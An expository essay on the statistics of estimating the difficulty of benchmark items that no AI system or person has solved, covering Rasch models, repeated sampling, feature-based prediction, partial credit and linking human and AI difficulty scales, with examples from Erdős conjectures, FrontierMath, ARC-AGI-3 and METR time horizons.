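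The test avoids some of the faults described above. It needs no answer key, because a system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. A false conjecture is still a solvable item, because the system can disprove it. But a conjecture might be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms, and then nobody could solve the item as posed. In Epoch AI's other set of open problems, a system must produce an object that a program can check, such as a particular graph, and some of those objects may not exist. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of these problems are unsolvable.

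Each of five systems had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four systems (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none.

The resulting response matrix has 340 cells, of which two hold a 1. These data alone don't determine the difficulty of any conjecture. An analyst first has to set aside the 66 conjectures that no system solved, since they have no finite difficulty. Astra solved both of the remaining conjectures and the other four systems solved neither, so those four have no finite ability and also have to be set aside. Astra then has two successes and no failures, which leaves nothing to estimate. Estimating difficulty for these conjectures would require taking the systems' abilities from other tests.

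One of the zeros also depends on the spending limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software metered its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which let Astra spend almost twice the intended $300. Astra disproved Erdős problem 1 at a true cost of $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count this because it was over the limit. The cell is 0 for Astra with $300 and would be 1 with $500, so an item response model would have to treat these as two different solvers.

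Epoch AI also gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varying software. If we treat these as repeated attempts by a single solver, which is only roughly right, we can estimate each conjecture's difficulty relative to Astra's ability. Where Astra always succeeded or always failed, the table gives a 5% bound instead.

| Conjecture | Attempts solved | Difficulty minus Astra's ability (logits) |
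|---|---|---|
| Problem 74 | 6 of 6 | below −0.4 |
| Problem 126 | 4 of 4 | below 0.1 |
| Problem 1 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Problems 548 and 571 | 1 of 3 each | 0.7 |
| An unsolved conjecture, two attempts | 0 of 2 | above −1.2 |
| An unsolved conjecture, three attempts | 0 of 3 | above −0.5 |
| An unsolved conjecture, five attempts | 0 of 5 | above 0.2 |

Astra failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 other conjectures, trying each between two and five times. So few attempts are weak evidence of how hard any one conjecture is. Three failures in a row, for example, are compatible with a conjecture slightly easier than problem 1, which Astra solved in half its attempts. Pooling the 172 failures would give a much higher bound, but only by assuming that the conjectures are equally hard, and the pool leaves out the ones that Astra happened to solve. Some of the 56 are probably far beyond Astra and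 others may have needed one more try, but the results don't show which.

When a problem is solved more than once, the attempts may not be independent. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged the two disproofs of problem 1 to be essentially the same argument. The six disproofs of problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, and the four proofs of problem 126 also contained three.

Some of the conjectures are also interdependent. Seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and one new idea might settle several of them. Three others each give a different answer (5, 6 or 7) to the same colouring problem, so a proof of one would disprove the other two. The Rasch model would treat the three results as separate evidence.

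The difficulty of one of these items would include both finding a proof and writing it in Lean, which can be very different tasks. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier Erdős problem, on unit distances. An OpenAI model's solution took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, while the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that Lean's library lacked. A system might therefore find the right argument and still fail the item.

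### Are open problems beyond human ability?

No person had solved any of the 68 conjectures by August 2026, but this doesn't show that they all lie above the human ceiling. An unsolved conjecture counts as a human failure in the response matrix only if somebody tried to solve it, and mathematicians rarely publish their failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's similar complaint about AI results: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Without a count of attempts, an analyst can't use the human results to compute even a lower bound on difficulty.

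A problem can remain open because few people have worked on it. In Bloom's experience, many of the Erdős problems that AI systems solved earlier were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten, and straightforward changes to well-known techniques were enough to solve them. The human entries for those problems were closer to blanks (not attempted) than to zeros (attempted and failed). Bloom chose the new set partly to avoid such cases, and most of its problems have received a lot of attention in recent decades. Problem 1 dates from 1931.

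Even if people have tried for a long time to solve a problem and failed, that is weak evidence of where it lies on the difficulty scale. Adamczewski and Bloom describe Astra's disproof of problem 74 as elementary, and Bloom has already recast the disproof of problem 1 in terms he finds more natural. People can evidently follow these arguments, and nothing in them shows that people could not have found them. Bloom accepts that some of the remaining problems may have surprisingly simple solutions.

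### Benchmarks that started near zero

Whole benchmarks can have the same problem as single items. When a benchmark is new and hard, almost every system scores close to 0%, so the data cover only the flat lower end of the curve. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a benchmark's difficulty as the capability level at which it is most sensitive, and a new benchmark may have no systems near that level. This is why Ho and colleagues suspected that their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks, the highest of which were well above the capabilities of the best systems of the time, were somewhat too high.

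They also reported wide error bars, which they calculated by moving one benchmark's difficulty away from its best value until the total misfit had risen by 5%. The bars are wide because, on the flat part of the curve, a large change in difficulty barely affects the predicted scores. The direction of the error is less certain than its size, because near-zero scores push a difficulty upwards while the penalty in their fit pulls large values back towards zero.

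The estimated gap between a system and a benchmark also depends on the choice of curve. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it explained the scores about as well (an R-squared of 0.868, against 0.864). On the logistic curve, a score close to 0% at least suggests a large gap. On the straight line, every system below the cut-off scores exactly 0%, so the size of the gap can't be estimated from that score.

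On FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3, scores in the flat part of the curve barely distinguish between systems of different ability. In data that Epoch AI published for an early edition of its index, 11 of the 12 results for systems released in 2024 were between 0% and 2%. Those systems ranged from 127 to 137 on the index, a gap equal to most of a year's progress at the frontier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and o1-mini on its high setting (137) both scored 1%.

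Suppose an analyst had only such results and knew that a system at 130 scored 1%. A benchmark with difficulty 153 and slope 0.2 would produce that score, and so would one with difficulty 176 and slope 0.1. For a system at 134, the two curves predict about 2% and 1.5%, which are too close to separate in practice. At 150, they predict 35% and 7%. GPT-5 later reached that level and scored 25%, which made it possible for the first time to estimate roughly how difficult the benchmark was.

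Tier 4 is a harder test of the warning. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 problems.

Epoch AI had not released benchmark difficulties when it introduced its index, though *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* mentions a plan to do so. The current account of its method gives difficulties only for WeirdML and ARC-AGI, so a before-and-after comparison for Tier 4 has to start from scores. This comparison uses o3's index score of 147 as a rough stand-in for that of the best system at launch. Allowing for faulty problems raises that system's 5% score to about 8%. The slopes of ARC-AGI and WeirdML then give two forecasts for Astra, which has an index score of 166.

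| Assumed slope | Difficulty implied by the launch score | Predicted score for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 (WeirdML) | 177 | 29% |
| 0.21 (ARC-AGI) | 158 | 83% |
| 0.32 (chosen to match Astra's score) | 154 or 155 | 98% |

Both forecasts overestimated the difficulty of Tier 4, as Ho and colleagues would have expected. The size of the error depends heavily on the slope, which no one could have estimated from a few scores near zero. Some of the error also comes from using a single number for ability. Replacing Astra's general score with its mathematics score of 170 raises the second forecast from 83% to 92%. The launch score was also imprecise, since 5% of the original 50 problems is two or three problems.

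Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, rose even faster. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported a best score of 0.5% at its launch in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra reached 63% in September. Epoch AI's fit does not include ARC-AGI-3, so the benchmark has no difficulty value on that scale, old or new.

People can solve every ARC-AGI-3 environment. In March, when AI systems scored near zero, an analyst using only AI results would have placed the benchmark near the top of the difficulty scale, far above tests that most people would fail. Those scores reflected the limits of the systems available that month. The software around the system also affected the results. Astra scored 63% with the foundation's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9% with an alternative that used features OpenAI designed for managing context. Treated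 as success rates, those two scores are more than 6 logits apart, although the model and puzzles were the same.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Fifteen of the 17 were among the 66 conjectures that every system had failed in the fixed-budget run. Their columns in that run's results were identical to those of the 51 still unsolved, so no analysis of the run could have picked them out.

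## Ways to get a finite estimate for an unsolved item

Analysts can get a finite difficulty estimate for an unsolved item by applying a statistical correction, running more attempts, predicting difficulty from the item's features, or scoring partial progress. Statistical corrections add no information about the item. The other methods can add some, but several of them need a known solution, which nobody has for a problem beyond human ability.

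### Statistical corrections

The simplest correction replaces the item's 0 successes with a small fraction, commonly 0.3 or 0.5. The program then finds the difficulty at which the model expects that many successes. For the four solvers of ability 0, 1, 2 and 3 who each failed an item once, the estimated difficulty depends on the fraction chosen.

| Successes counted instead of 0 | Estimated difficulty (logits) |
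|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.7 |
| 0.01 | 8.0 |

Thomas Warm's weighted likelihood method, published in 1989, doesn't require choosing a fraction by hand. Warm designed it to reduce the bias in maximum likelihood estimates of ability, and it also gives finite values for perfect and zero scores. In the Rasch model, it works the same way for items. The method multiplies the likelihood by the square root of the information, which measures how precisely these solvers' results could locate an item at each difficulty. Information falls towards zero as an item moves out of the solvers' range, so the product peaks at a finite difficulty even when every solver fails. For the four failures, this gives an estimate of 4.3.

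That value depends only on the solvers' abilities and the number of attempts, so every item that these four solvers each fail once gets 4.3. If each solver fails 100 times, the estimate rises to 8.7, and every further tenfold increase in attempts adds 2.3 logits. The 5% lower bound rises at the same rate, so after many failures Warm's estimate is just that bound plus about 1.8 logits.

A hierarchical model estimates the prior's mean and spread from the other items, so the analyst doesn't have to choose them. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach to success rates in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fitting a beta distribution, a flexible curve over rates from 0 to 1, to one model's results across a benchmark. The fit can include problems with no successes, and it predicted the share of problems solved within many attempts better than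 earlier methods. But it can't distinguish the difficulty of two problems that the model has failed equally often.

The shape of such a distribution near zero is also mostly an assumption. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n attempts per problem determine only n numerical features of the distribution of success rates, however many problems the benchmark contains. Their example uses a public dataset of Llama-3-70B's results on 128 competition maths problems, with 10,000 attempts per problem. An analyst with only 16 attempts at each of an unlimited number of similar problems could not tell whether 0.003% or 7.5% of them would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The estimate from the full data is 3.1%.

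A prior learned from easier items can also fail to predict an item unlike them. Singh and Singh fitted a beta distribution to a set of school word problems, and it predicted that 0.001% of them would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, while the full data suggested 0.2%. Nearly all of the difference came from one problem that the model solved 13 times in 10,000. The model solved every other problem in more than 20% of attempts, so a smooth curve fitted to those rates gave almost no probability to a problem that hard.

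### More attempts by the same solver

Failing a task in each of a few attempts is weak evidence that the task is out of reach. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding model failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Two modified versions of the agent then solved seven of those tasks, in 10 of 664 runs. The paper does not attribute these successes to the modifications, because a task that the original agent solves one time in ten has a 43% chance of going unsolved in eight runs.

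If a solver's success rate on an item is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, about 30,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Conversely, n failures in a row rule out rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. In the Rasch model, the success rate converts into logits as follows:

$$b - \theta = \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

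| Success rate | Difficulty minus ability (logits) | Attempts for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.2 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 3,000,000 |

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) classes a problem as one the model cannot solve if the model's success rate is below about 2.3%, a threshold it sets using the rule of three. About 130 straight failures would establish a rate that low, but a problem at the threshold is only 3.7 logits above the model's ability.

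*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) takes repeated sampling much further with a method called PassUntil, which draws answers until one or two are correct, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. It then divides the number of correct answers by the number of attempts. An estimate from one or two successes is uncertain by roughly a logit, but the method still detected success rates near 1 in 100,000 in small language models that an ordinary test would have scored at zero.

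A weak system's rare successes can be informative about problems it nearly always fails. Hu and colleagues trained models of increasing size, fitted a curve to the results of those with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and used it to predict the results of a model with 2.4 billion. They predicted a success rate of 5.987% on a set of programming problems, and the model achieved 5.990%. Their other three predictions were off by 2% to 19%.

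The method has limits for unsolved items. Guessing must have almost no chance of success, so Hu and colleagues removed film titles made up of common words from a task about identifying films from emoji. On three of eight tasks about learning unusual patterns from examples, some of the smallest models still had no successes after 100,000 attempts. For programming problems with too few successes, the researchers used the probability that a model assigned to the known correct answer, which nobody could calculate for a problem whose answer is unknown.

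The same difficulty affects the method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), which forecasts rare harmful outputs. It measures how likely each prompt is to produce a particular output, then uses the highest probabilities in a small sample of prompts to forecast the highest in a much larger one. Its forecasts of misuse across 90,000 prompts, made from 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. An analyst could apply the same method to different wordings of a hard problem. However, most of the experiments calculated the probability of a specified output, and an unsolved problem has no known correct answer to specify. Counting successes across wordings would still work if people could check the answers, but it would again require many samples.

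Sampling alone leaves many items unresolved. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that the chance of failing every attempt at a single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, while a benchmark's average improves more slowly because a few problems have extremely low success rates. Their method counts the problems whose success rates are too low to measure with the available samples, but it can't determine each problem's rate.

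In the public data that Singh and Singh analysed, Llama-3-70B failed 87 of 140 programming contest problems in all 10,000 attempts. The rule of three puts each of these problems at least 8.1 logits above the model, but the failures don't show which of the 87 are harder. Counting each zero as half a success puts them all 9.9 logits above the model. This choice alone lowers the estimated share of problems unsolved after 1,000 attempts from 71% to 68%. Contest problems are written for people to solve, so 10,000 failures by one model are not evidence that a problem is beyond human ability.

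### When attempts are not independent

Fresh runs of the same model from the same prompt are close to independent if they share no memory. Kazdan and colleagues assume a fixed success rate on each problem, so their method doesn't cover systems that revise an answer after a failed attempt. Such a system's chance of success may rise with each attempt, or the system may keep repeating the same mistake.

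Attempts can also share a cause of failure that the analyst doesn't see. Suppose a model succeeds 1% of the time with one wording in a hundred and never with the others, for an average success rate of 1 in 10,000. In 30,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 95% if the analyst picks a new wording at random each time, but about 1% if the analyst picks one wording at random and keeps it. A long run of failures with one wording therefore gives a lower bound on difficulty only for that wording.

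Even a well-measured success rate describes a particular setup. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) defines an item's success probability relative to one agent and one grader. The gap in logits between the item's difficulty and the agent's ability also depends on the response curve. A success rate of 1 in 10,000 implies a gap of 9.2 on the logistic curve but 6.3 on the rescaled normal curve.

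### Predicting difficulty from an item's features

Gerhard Fischer's linear logistic test model, published in 1973, predicts an item's difficulty from properties that an analyst can list before anyone attempts it:

$$b_i = c + \sum_k q_{ik}\eta_k$$

Here $q_{ik}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in item $i$, $\eta_k$ is the number of logits each unit of the feature adds, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose that in mental addition each digit adds 0.5 logits, each carry adds 0.8, and $c$ is −2. A three-digit sum with two carries then has a difficulty of 1.1. A 12-digit sum with nine carries has a difficulty of 11.2, even if nobody has got one right.

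The second number is valid only if each carry adds as much difficulty to a long sum as to a short one. If people run out of working memory after six digits, the real difficulty rises faster than the formula predicts, and data from shorter sums can't reveal this. Fischer's original model also assumes that the listed features determine difficulty exactly, so two items with the same features must be equally hard.

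Fitting the formula only to solved items also introduces selection bias. Suppose experts rate how demanding each item is, average difficulty rises by 2 logits per rating level, and difficulty within each level has a standard deviation of 2 logits. Suppose also that current systems solve every item below 6 logits and none above.

| Demand rating | Average difficulty of all items | Average difficulty of solved items |
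|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 5.0 |

At higher ratings, a larger share of the solved items are unusually easy for their rating. A straight line through the last column therefore predicts a difficulty of 6.2 for items rated 5, but their true average is 10. An analyst can reduce this bias by fitting the features to the whole response matrix, because the unsolved items then contribute lower bounds on difficulty.

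The General Scales project, described by Zhou and colleagues, is a much larger attempt to explain success through an item's features. It uses 18 rubrics, each rating an item's demand on one dimension, such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's minds. Ratings run from 0, meaning no demand, to 5+, which covers everything from 5 upwards. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks, and the researchers compared the ratings with the results of 15 language models.

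The project compares abilities with demands on each dimension instead of adding up the demands. If a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four dimensions and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the profile predicts failure because the second ability is too low, and the system's strength on the third dimension doesn't compensate. The researchers also trained a separate program to predict success on single items from the ratings. It did better than programs based on numerical summaries of the item's text or on fine-tuned language models, especially on tasks and benchmarks not seen in training.

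This is good evidence that visible features give some information about new items. However, items from a new benchmark may be no harder than the training items, so the result doesn't test prediction beyond the range of every solver. The scales have no upper limit in principle, but items far above level 5 all share the rating 5+, so the rating can't rank them against each other. A rater must also judge an unsolved problem from its statement. GPT-6 Astra's disproof of Erdős problem 74 turned out to be elementary, and a rater who expected a long and difficult argument would have overestimated the problem's demands.

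One of the rubrics, volume, covers items that are hard because they contain a lot of work. Ten simple additions marked as a single item are harder than one, because each is another chance to make a mistake, even though none requires more skill. A difficulty estimate that ignores volume would not distinguish a long routine calculation from a problem that needs a new idea.

Language models can also estimate difficulty directly. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, asked ten models to rate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale of 1 to 10, and compared the ratings with difficulties calculated from students' results. The best models ordered the questions moderately well but consistently underestimated their difficulty. The models did much worse on questions with pictures or diagrams, which they received as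 written descriptions. Telling a model about the students' background changed its ratings only slightly and inconsistently, so the ratings were a poor guide to how difficulty varies between populations.

This benchmark provides little information about the top of the scale. Brant and colleagues converted the official difficulties from −3 to 3 logits into ratings from 1 to 10, and gave every question above 3 logits a 10. A model could therefore match the official ratings perfectly without distinguishing between the hardest questions. Students' results were also available for detecting and correcting the underestimation, but no such results exist for a problem that nobody has solved.

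GPT-5.4 rated the tasks in METR's suite on about 25 mostly yes-or-no features, including whether known methods would be enough and whether a system could check its progress with little effort. Almost none of these features reliably explained why four AI systems did better or worse on particular tasks than their time horizons predicted. The three features expected to matter most had small effects, one of them in the wrong direction. The suite covers a narrow range of mostly software tasks and the ratings may be faulty, so the features could still matter elsewhere. But there is little basis for using them to estimate the difficulty of unsolved tasks if they don't clearly explain success on tasks that systems can solve.

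### Partial credit and subgoals

An item that nobody has completed may still contain steps that some solvers complete. Geoff Masters's partial credit model, published in 1982, extends the Rasch model to items scored in ordered steps. A step's difficulty is the ability at which a solver is equally likely to get the score just below the step and the score just above it. The early steps of an unsolved item can have finite estimates, but the last step has none because nobody has reached full marks.

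A difficulty estimate based on partial scores also depends on the scoring rule. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that research and present information online, divides each task into checkpoints made up of steps. Suppose a task has two checkpoints with four steps each, and a system completes all four steps in the first and two in the second. It scores 0% for complete success, 50% for completed checkpoints and 75% for the average share of steps completed per checkpoint.

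A system can complete some steps of a task yet almost never complete the whole task. In the robot tasks of *HeLM* (2026), several baseline methods completed some subtasks but had near-zero success on most full tasks, because they did the subtasks in the wrong order or failed to stop at the right time. Scoring each subtask separately misses those errors.

Even when no such errors occur, the difficulties of the steps don't add up to the difficulty of the whole. *MOOSE-Star* (2026), a paper on training language models to generate scientific hypotheses, notes that if a hypothesis requires k separate ideas and the chance of finding each is p, the chance of finding all of them in one attempt is roughly $p^k$. The next table applies this rule to an item with ten independent steps, each with a difficulty of 0.

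| Solver's ability | Success on each step | Success on the whole item | Difficulty inferred from the whole item |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 6 in 10 billion | 19.3 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| 2 | 88% | 28% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 98% | 83% | 2.4 |

Adding the ten step difficulties gives 0, but a solver needs an ability of about 2.6 to complete the item half the time. No single Rasch difficulty fits the four solvers, because the estimate is 19.3 logits from the weakest solver's success rate and 2.4 from the strongest solver's. Converting a tiny success rate into logits can therefore greatly overestimate the difficulty of a long task. Hu and colleagues prove that, under their model of how success grows with size, gains on easy steps speed up progress at first, but the hardest step eventually limits it as systems improve.

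The multiplication rule fails when steps depend on the same insight. If a system finds that insight 1% of the time and can then complete all ten steps, its success rate on the whole problem is 1%, but multiplying the ten steps' individual 1% rates gives 1 in $10^{20}$.

When its assumptions hold, testing steps separately can raise the lower bound on difficulty with few runs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies dangerous tasks that an evaluator splits into milestones. The evaluator starts the AI system at each milestone in turn, with the earlier work already done. Suppose there are four milestones and the system fails ten times at each. With 97.5% confidence, its chance of completing all four in a single uninterrupted run is at most about 6 in 100,000. Forty failures at the whole task would only show that the chance is at most 9%.

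The risk over many attempts depends on what the system loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the start, the 40 failures show that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts at individual milestones. If it keeps its progress, the same failures support that bound for only 10 attempts. Both figures depend on two assumptions that the tests don't check: that the system can't skip a milestone or take another route, and that it does no better from a position it reaches itself than from the one the evaluator prepared.

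Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, found that the milestone method underestimated the true success rate on many real tasks because its assumptions were too restrictive. A second method, in which experts guide the system, underestimated it on every task, and by a larger margin. Converting these underestimates into difficulties would make the tasks seem harder than they are.

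For a problem that no one has solved, the evaluator may not know what the milestones are. Mathematicians can sometimes show that a conjecture would follow from several smaller claims, and those claims can serve as milestones. But one of them may be false, or harder to prove than the conjecture. A system could also solve the problem without using any of them.

### Bounds, ranks and distances

| Method | What it can give | What that requires |
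|---|---|---|
| Fractional scores or Warm's method | A lower bound with an amount added by convention | A correct response model |
| Hierarchical prior | An estimate for a group of unsolved items | Unsolved items that follow the distribution fitted to the others |
| Repeated attempts, all failures | A lower bound | Independent attempts and checkable answers |
| Repeated attempts, some successes | A distance from that solver, and a rank among items it has solved | A response curve that holds at very low success rates |
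| Item features | A rank, or a distance under Fischer's model | Features that people can judge without a solution, and a relation that holds beyond solved items |
| Failures at every milestone | A stronger lower bound | A known route to the solution |
| Partial scores | A rank or distance for the steps that some solvers complete | A scoring rule fixed in advance |

Of these methods, only repeated sampling can use its own results to measure a distance for the whole item, and it does so by producing a success, after which the item is no longer unsolved. Feature-based estimates can place an item before it is solved. Researchers could test the ranks these estimates give by publishing them in advance and comparing them with later success rates. The test would have to include items that remain unsolved, because leaving them out would repeat the selection bias. Testing the distances would require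 enough later attempts to measure each item's success rate.

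## Linking human test-takers and AI systems

AI results alone are not enough to estimate how far an item's difficulty exceeds human ability. An analyst has to put people and AI systems on the same scale, which requires something in common to link the two groups.

Human and AI difficulty scales can be linked through shared items or shared solvers. If people and AI systems attempt the same items, each group's results give every item a difficulty measured from that group's own zero. The average difference between the two sets of difficulties is the distance between the two zeros. When the same solvers take two tests, their results connect the items on one to those on the other, as in Ho and colleagues' scale for 38 benchmarks.

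Shared solvers can link two tests, but they cannot link people to AI systems, because no solver is both. That link has to come from shared items or from an outside measurement, such as the time a person needs to solve an item. Even then, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, choosing a common zero and unit does not make abilities comparable across groups unless the items also work the same way in each group.

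### School tests across grades

Schools want to know how much children learn from year to year, but a nine-year-old and a twelve-year-old don't take the same maths test. Briggs simulates the usual solution for four school grades in *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*. Each grade takes a 20-item test that shares 10 items with the next grade's test. The grades have average abilities of 0, 0.8, 1.4 and 1.8 logits, with 1,000 simulated pupils in each.

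The program first fits each grade separately and sets its average ability to 0. The items that grades 3 and 4 share come out 0.82 logits easier in grade 4, so the average fourth-grader must be 0.82 logits above the average third-grader. The same comparison gives a difference of 0.57 logits between grades 4 and 5 and 0.40 between grades 5 and 6. Adding all three puts grade 6 1.78 logits above grade 3, close to the true difference of 1.8.

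Briggs also fits all four grades at once, requiring each shared item to have the same difficulty in every grade, and again gets 1.78. The joint fit avoids carrying an error in one link into every later grade, but it assumes that one ability and one model hold for all pupils. The choice of shared items matters under both methods, because items on material pupils should already have mastered can show a different pattern of growth from items on material they are just starting to learn.

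School tests are a favourable case for linking. Neighbouring grades overlap heavily in ability, and Briggs chose the difficulties so that the average pupil in each grade would get about half the items right. A fourth-grader was a third-grader a year earlier, so a shared item probably calls on the same skills in both grades. AI systems have no such connection to people. *Position* (2025) argues that human tests are calibrated on a particular human population, and that an item may work differently for a solver outside that population.

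### Where the link gets its information

A shared item helps link two groups only if each group has some successes and some failures on it. Suppose the Rasch model holds and 1,000 people of ability 0 each attempt four items once.

| Item's difficulty (logits) | Expected successes | Standard error of the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 119 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.05 | Usually no finite estimate |

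In 96% of such samples, nobody solves the last item. Results from people who fail every item above the ceiling can't rank those items, because the results are identical for each one. Likewise, AI results can't rank items at the bottom of the scale that every AI system solves, because they give those items no finite difficulty.

Only items that some members of each group solve and others fail can link people and AI systems, and there may be few such items. When AI systems were much weaker than people, most items that separated one person from another were too hard for every system. As the systems improve, they start to solve all of those items. Results from older, weaker systems then become valuable because those systems still fail some items that people find moderately hard.

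AI results alone determine the difficulty order of items that no human can solve, whether or not the AI systems are linked to human test-takers. Linking adds an estimate of how far the difficulty of those items exceeds human ability.

### How the error grows with distance

In the simplest case, the two scales differ only in their zeros, and one shift aligns them everywhere. But a logit measures distance relative to how erratic solvers are, so a human logit and an AI logit may differ in size. The link then needs a slope $A$ as well as a shift. If $m$ is the average AI-estimated difficulty of the shared items and $c$ is their average difficulty on the human scale, an item at $b$ on the AI scale goes to

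$$b_{\text{human}} = c + A(b - m)$$

Both $c$ and $A$ come from a limited number of shared items, so each has a standard error. For a straight line fitted around its centre, the two errors are independent, and the error in the linked difficulty is

$$s(b) = \sqrt{s_c^2 + s_A^2 (b - m)^2}$$

If an analyst has 100 shared items whose AI-scale difficulties have a standard deviation of 1, and the human difficulties scatter around the line by about 0.5, the slope has a standard error of about 0.05. This contributes an error of 0.1 at 2 units from the centre of the shared items and 0.5 at 10 units. The table also shows the case where the shared items are spread half as widely, which doubles the error in the slope.

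| Distance from the centre of the shared items | Error, shared items spread by 1 | Error, shared items spread by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A scatter of 0.5 is probably too low. When Dhar and colleagues translated maths problems, their difficulty for the same AI models changed by 1.14 logits on average, which corresponds to a scatter of about 1.4. If people and AI systems disagreed that much about individual items, the errors in the table would nearly triple.

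An analyst can avoid the growing error by assuming that the slope is exactly 1, as a Rasch link does, but this replaces a known uncertainty with an untested assumption. If the true slope were 0.8, an item 10 units from the centre would be misplaced by 2 logits, and the reported standard error would still be 0.05. The formula also assumes that the line stays straight beyond the shared items, where human results cannot be used to detect a bend.

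The error in the slope affects every item above the ceiling in the same direction. A slope error of 0.05 widens or narrows the gap between items at 9 and 12 by only 0.15 logits, and the error can't change their order.

### METR's human times

METR links people and AI systems through the time people need to complete tasks. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The shortest, such as picking which of four files is likely to contain a password, take a person about a second, and the longest take up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

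A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no suitable human time. Seven machine-learning research tasks all have a length of 8 hours because people worked on them for a fixed time, and those people's average score became the threshold for success.

The model for an AI system's chance of success is then

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

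where $t$ is the task's length, $h$ is the system's time horizon and $\beta$ is a slope for that system. This is an item response model in which difficulty is the logarithm of human time, measured before any AI system attempts the task. Kwa and colleagues note two consequences. A system's horizon does not depend on which other systems took the test, and it comes out in hours and minutes instead of an abstract unit.

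A drawback of measuring difficulty by human completion time is that the result depends on which people are timed and how the analyst treats their times. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the staff who maintained one of METR's own code repositories. On the four issues with times for both groups, the contractors took between about 5 and 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. AI systems' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict, so the scale seems to measure difficulty for people who are new to a project.

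Failed attempts are a bigger problem for hard items. Excluding the set of very short tasks, people failed about half of their attempts, and more than half on many of the longer tasks. METR's method drops these failures. If one person finishes a task in 2 hours and three others give up after 8 hours each, the method gives the task a length of 2 hours. A simple survival model, which assumes a constant chance of finishing in each hour of work, divides the total time by the number of successes and gives a mean of 26 hours.

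Kwa and colleagues dropped failed attempts because some people lacked the expertise and the payment scheme encouraged others to guess or to give up early and move on to better-paid work. But they accept that this makes the longer tasks look shorter than they are. In a note that METR published in January 2026, an author agrees that counting each failure as "longer than X hours" would raise the estimated lengths.

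When treated as test-takers on METR's own scale, the human contractors succeeded half the time at a task length of only about 1.5 hours, even though they had up to 8 hours for each task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low because of the contractors' incentives.

Human timing data are scarcest for the longest tasks. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 lasting 8 hours or more, but measured human times for only five of these. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

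### Human time for a task that nobody finishes

METR confirmed that every task in the original suite was possible by checking that at least one person had completed it. The method therefore cannot assign a length to a task that no human can complete, because there would be no completion times to average.

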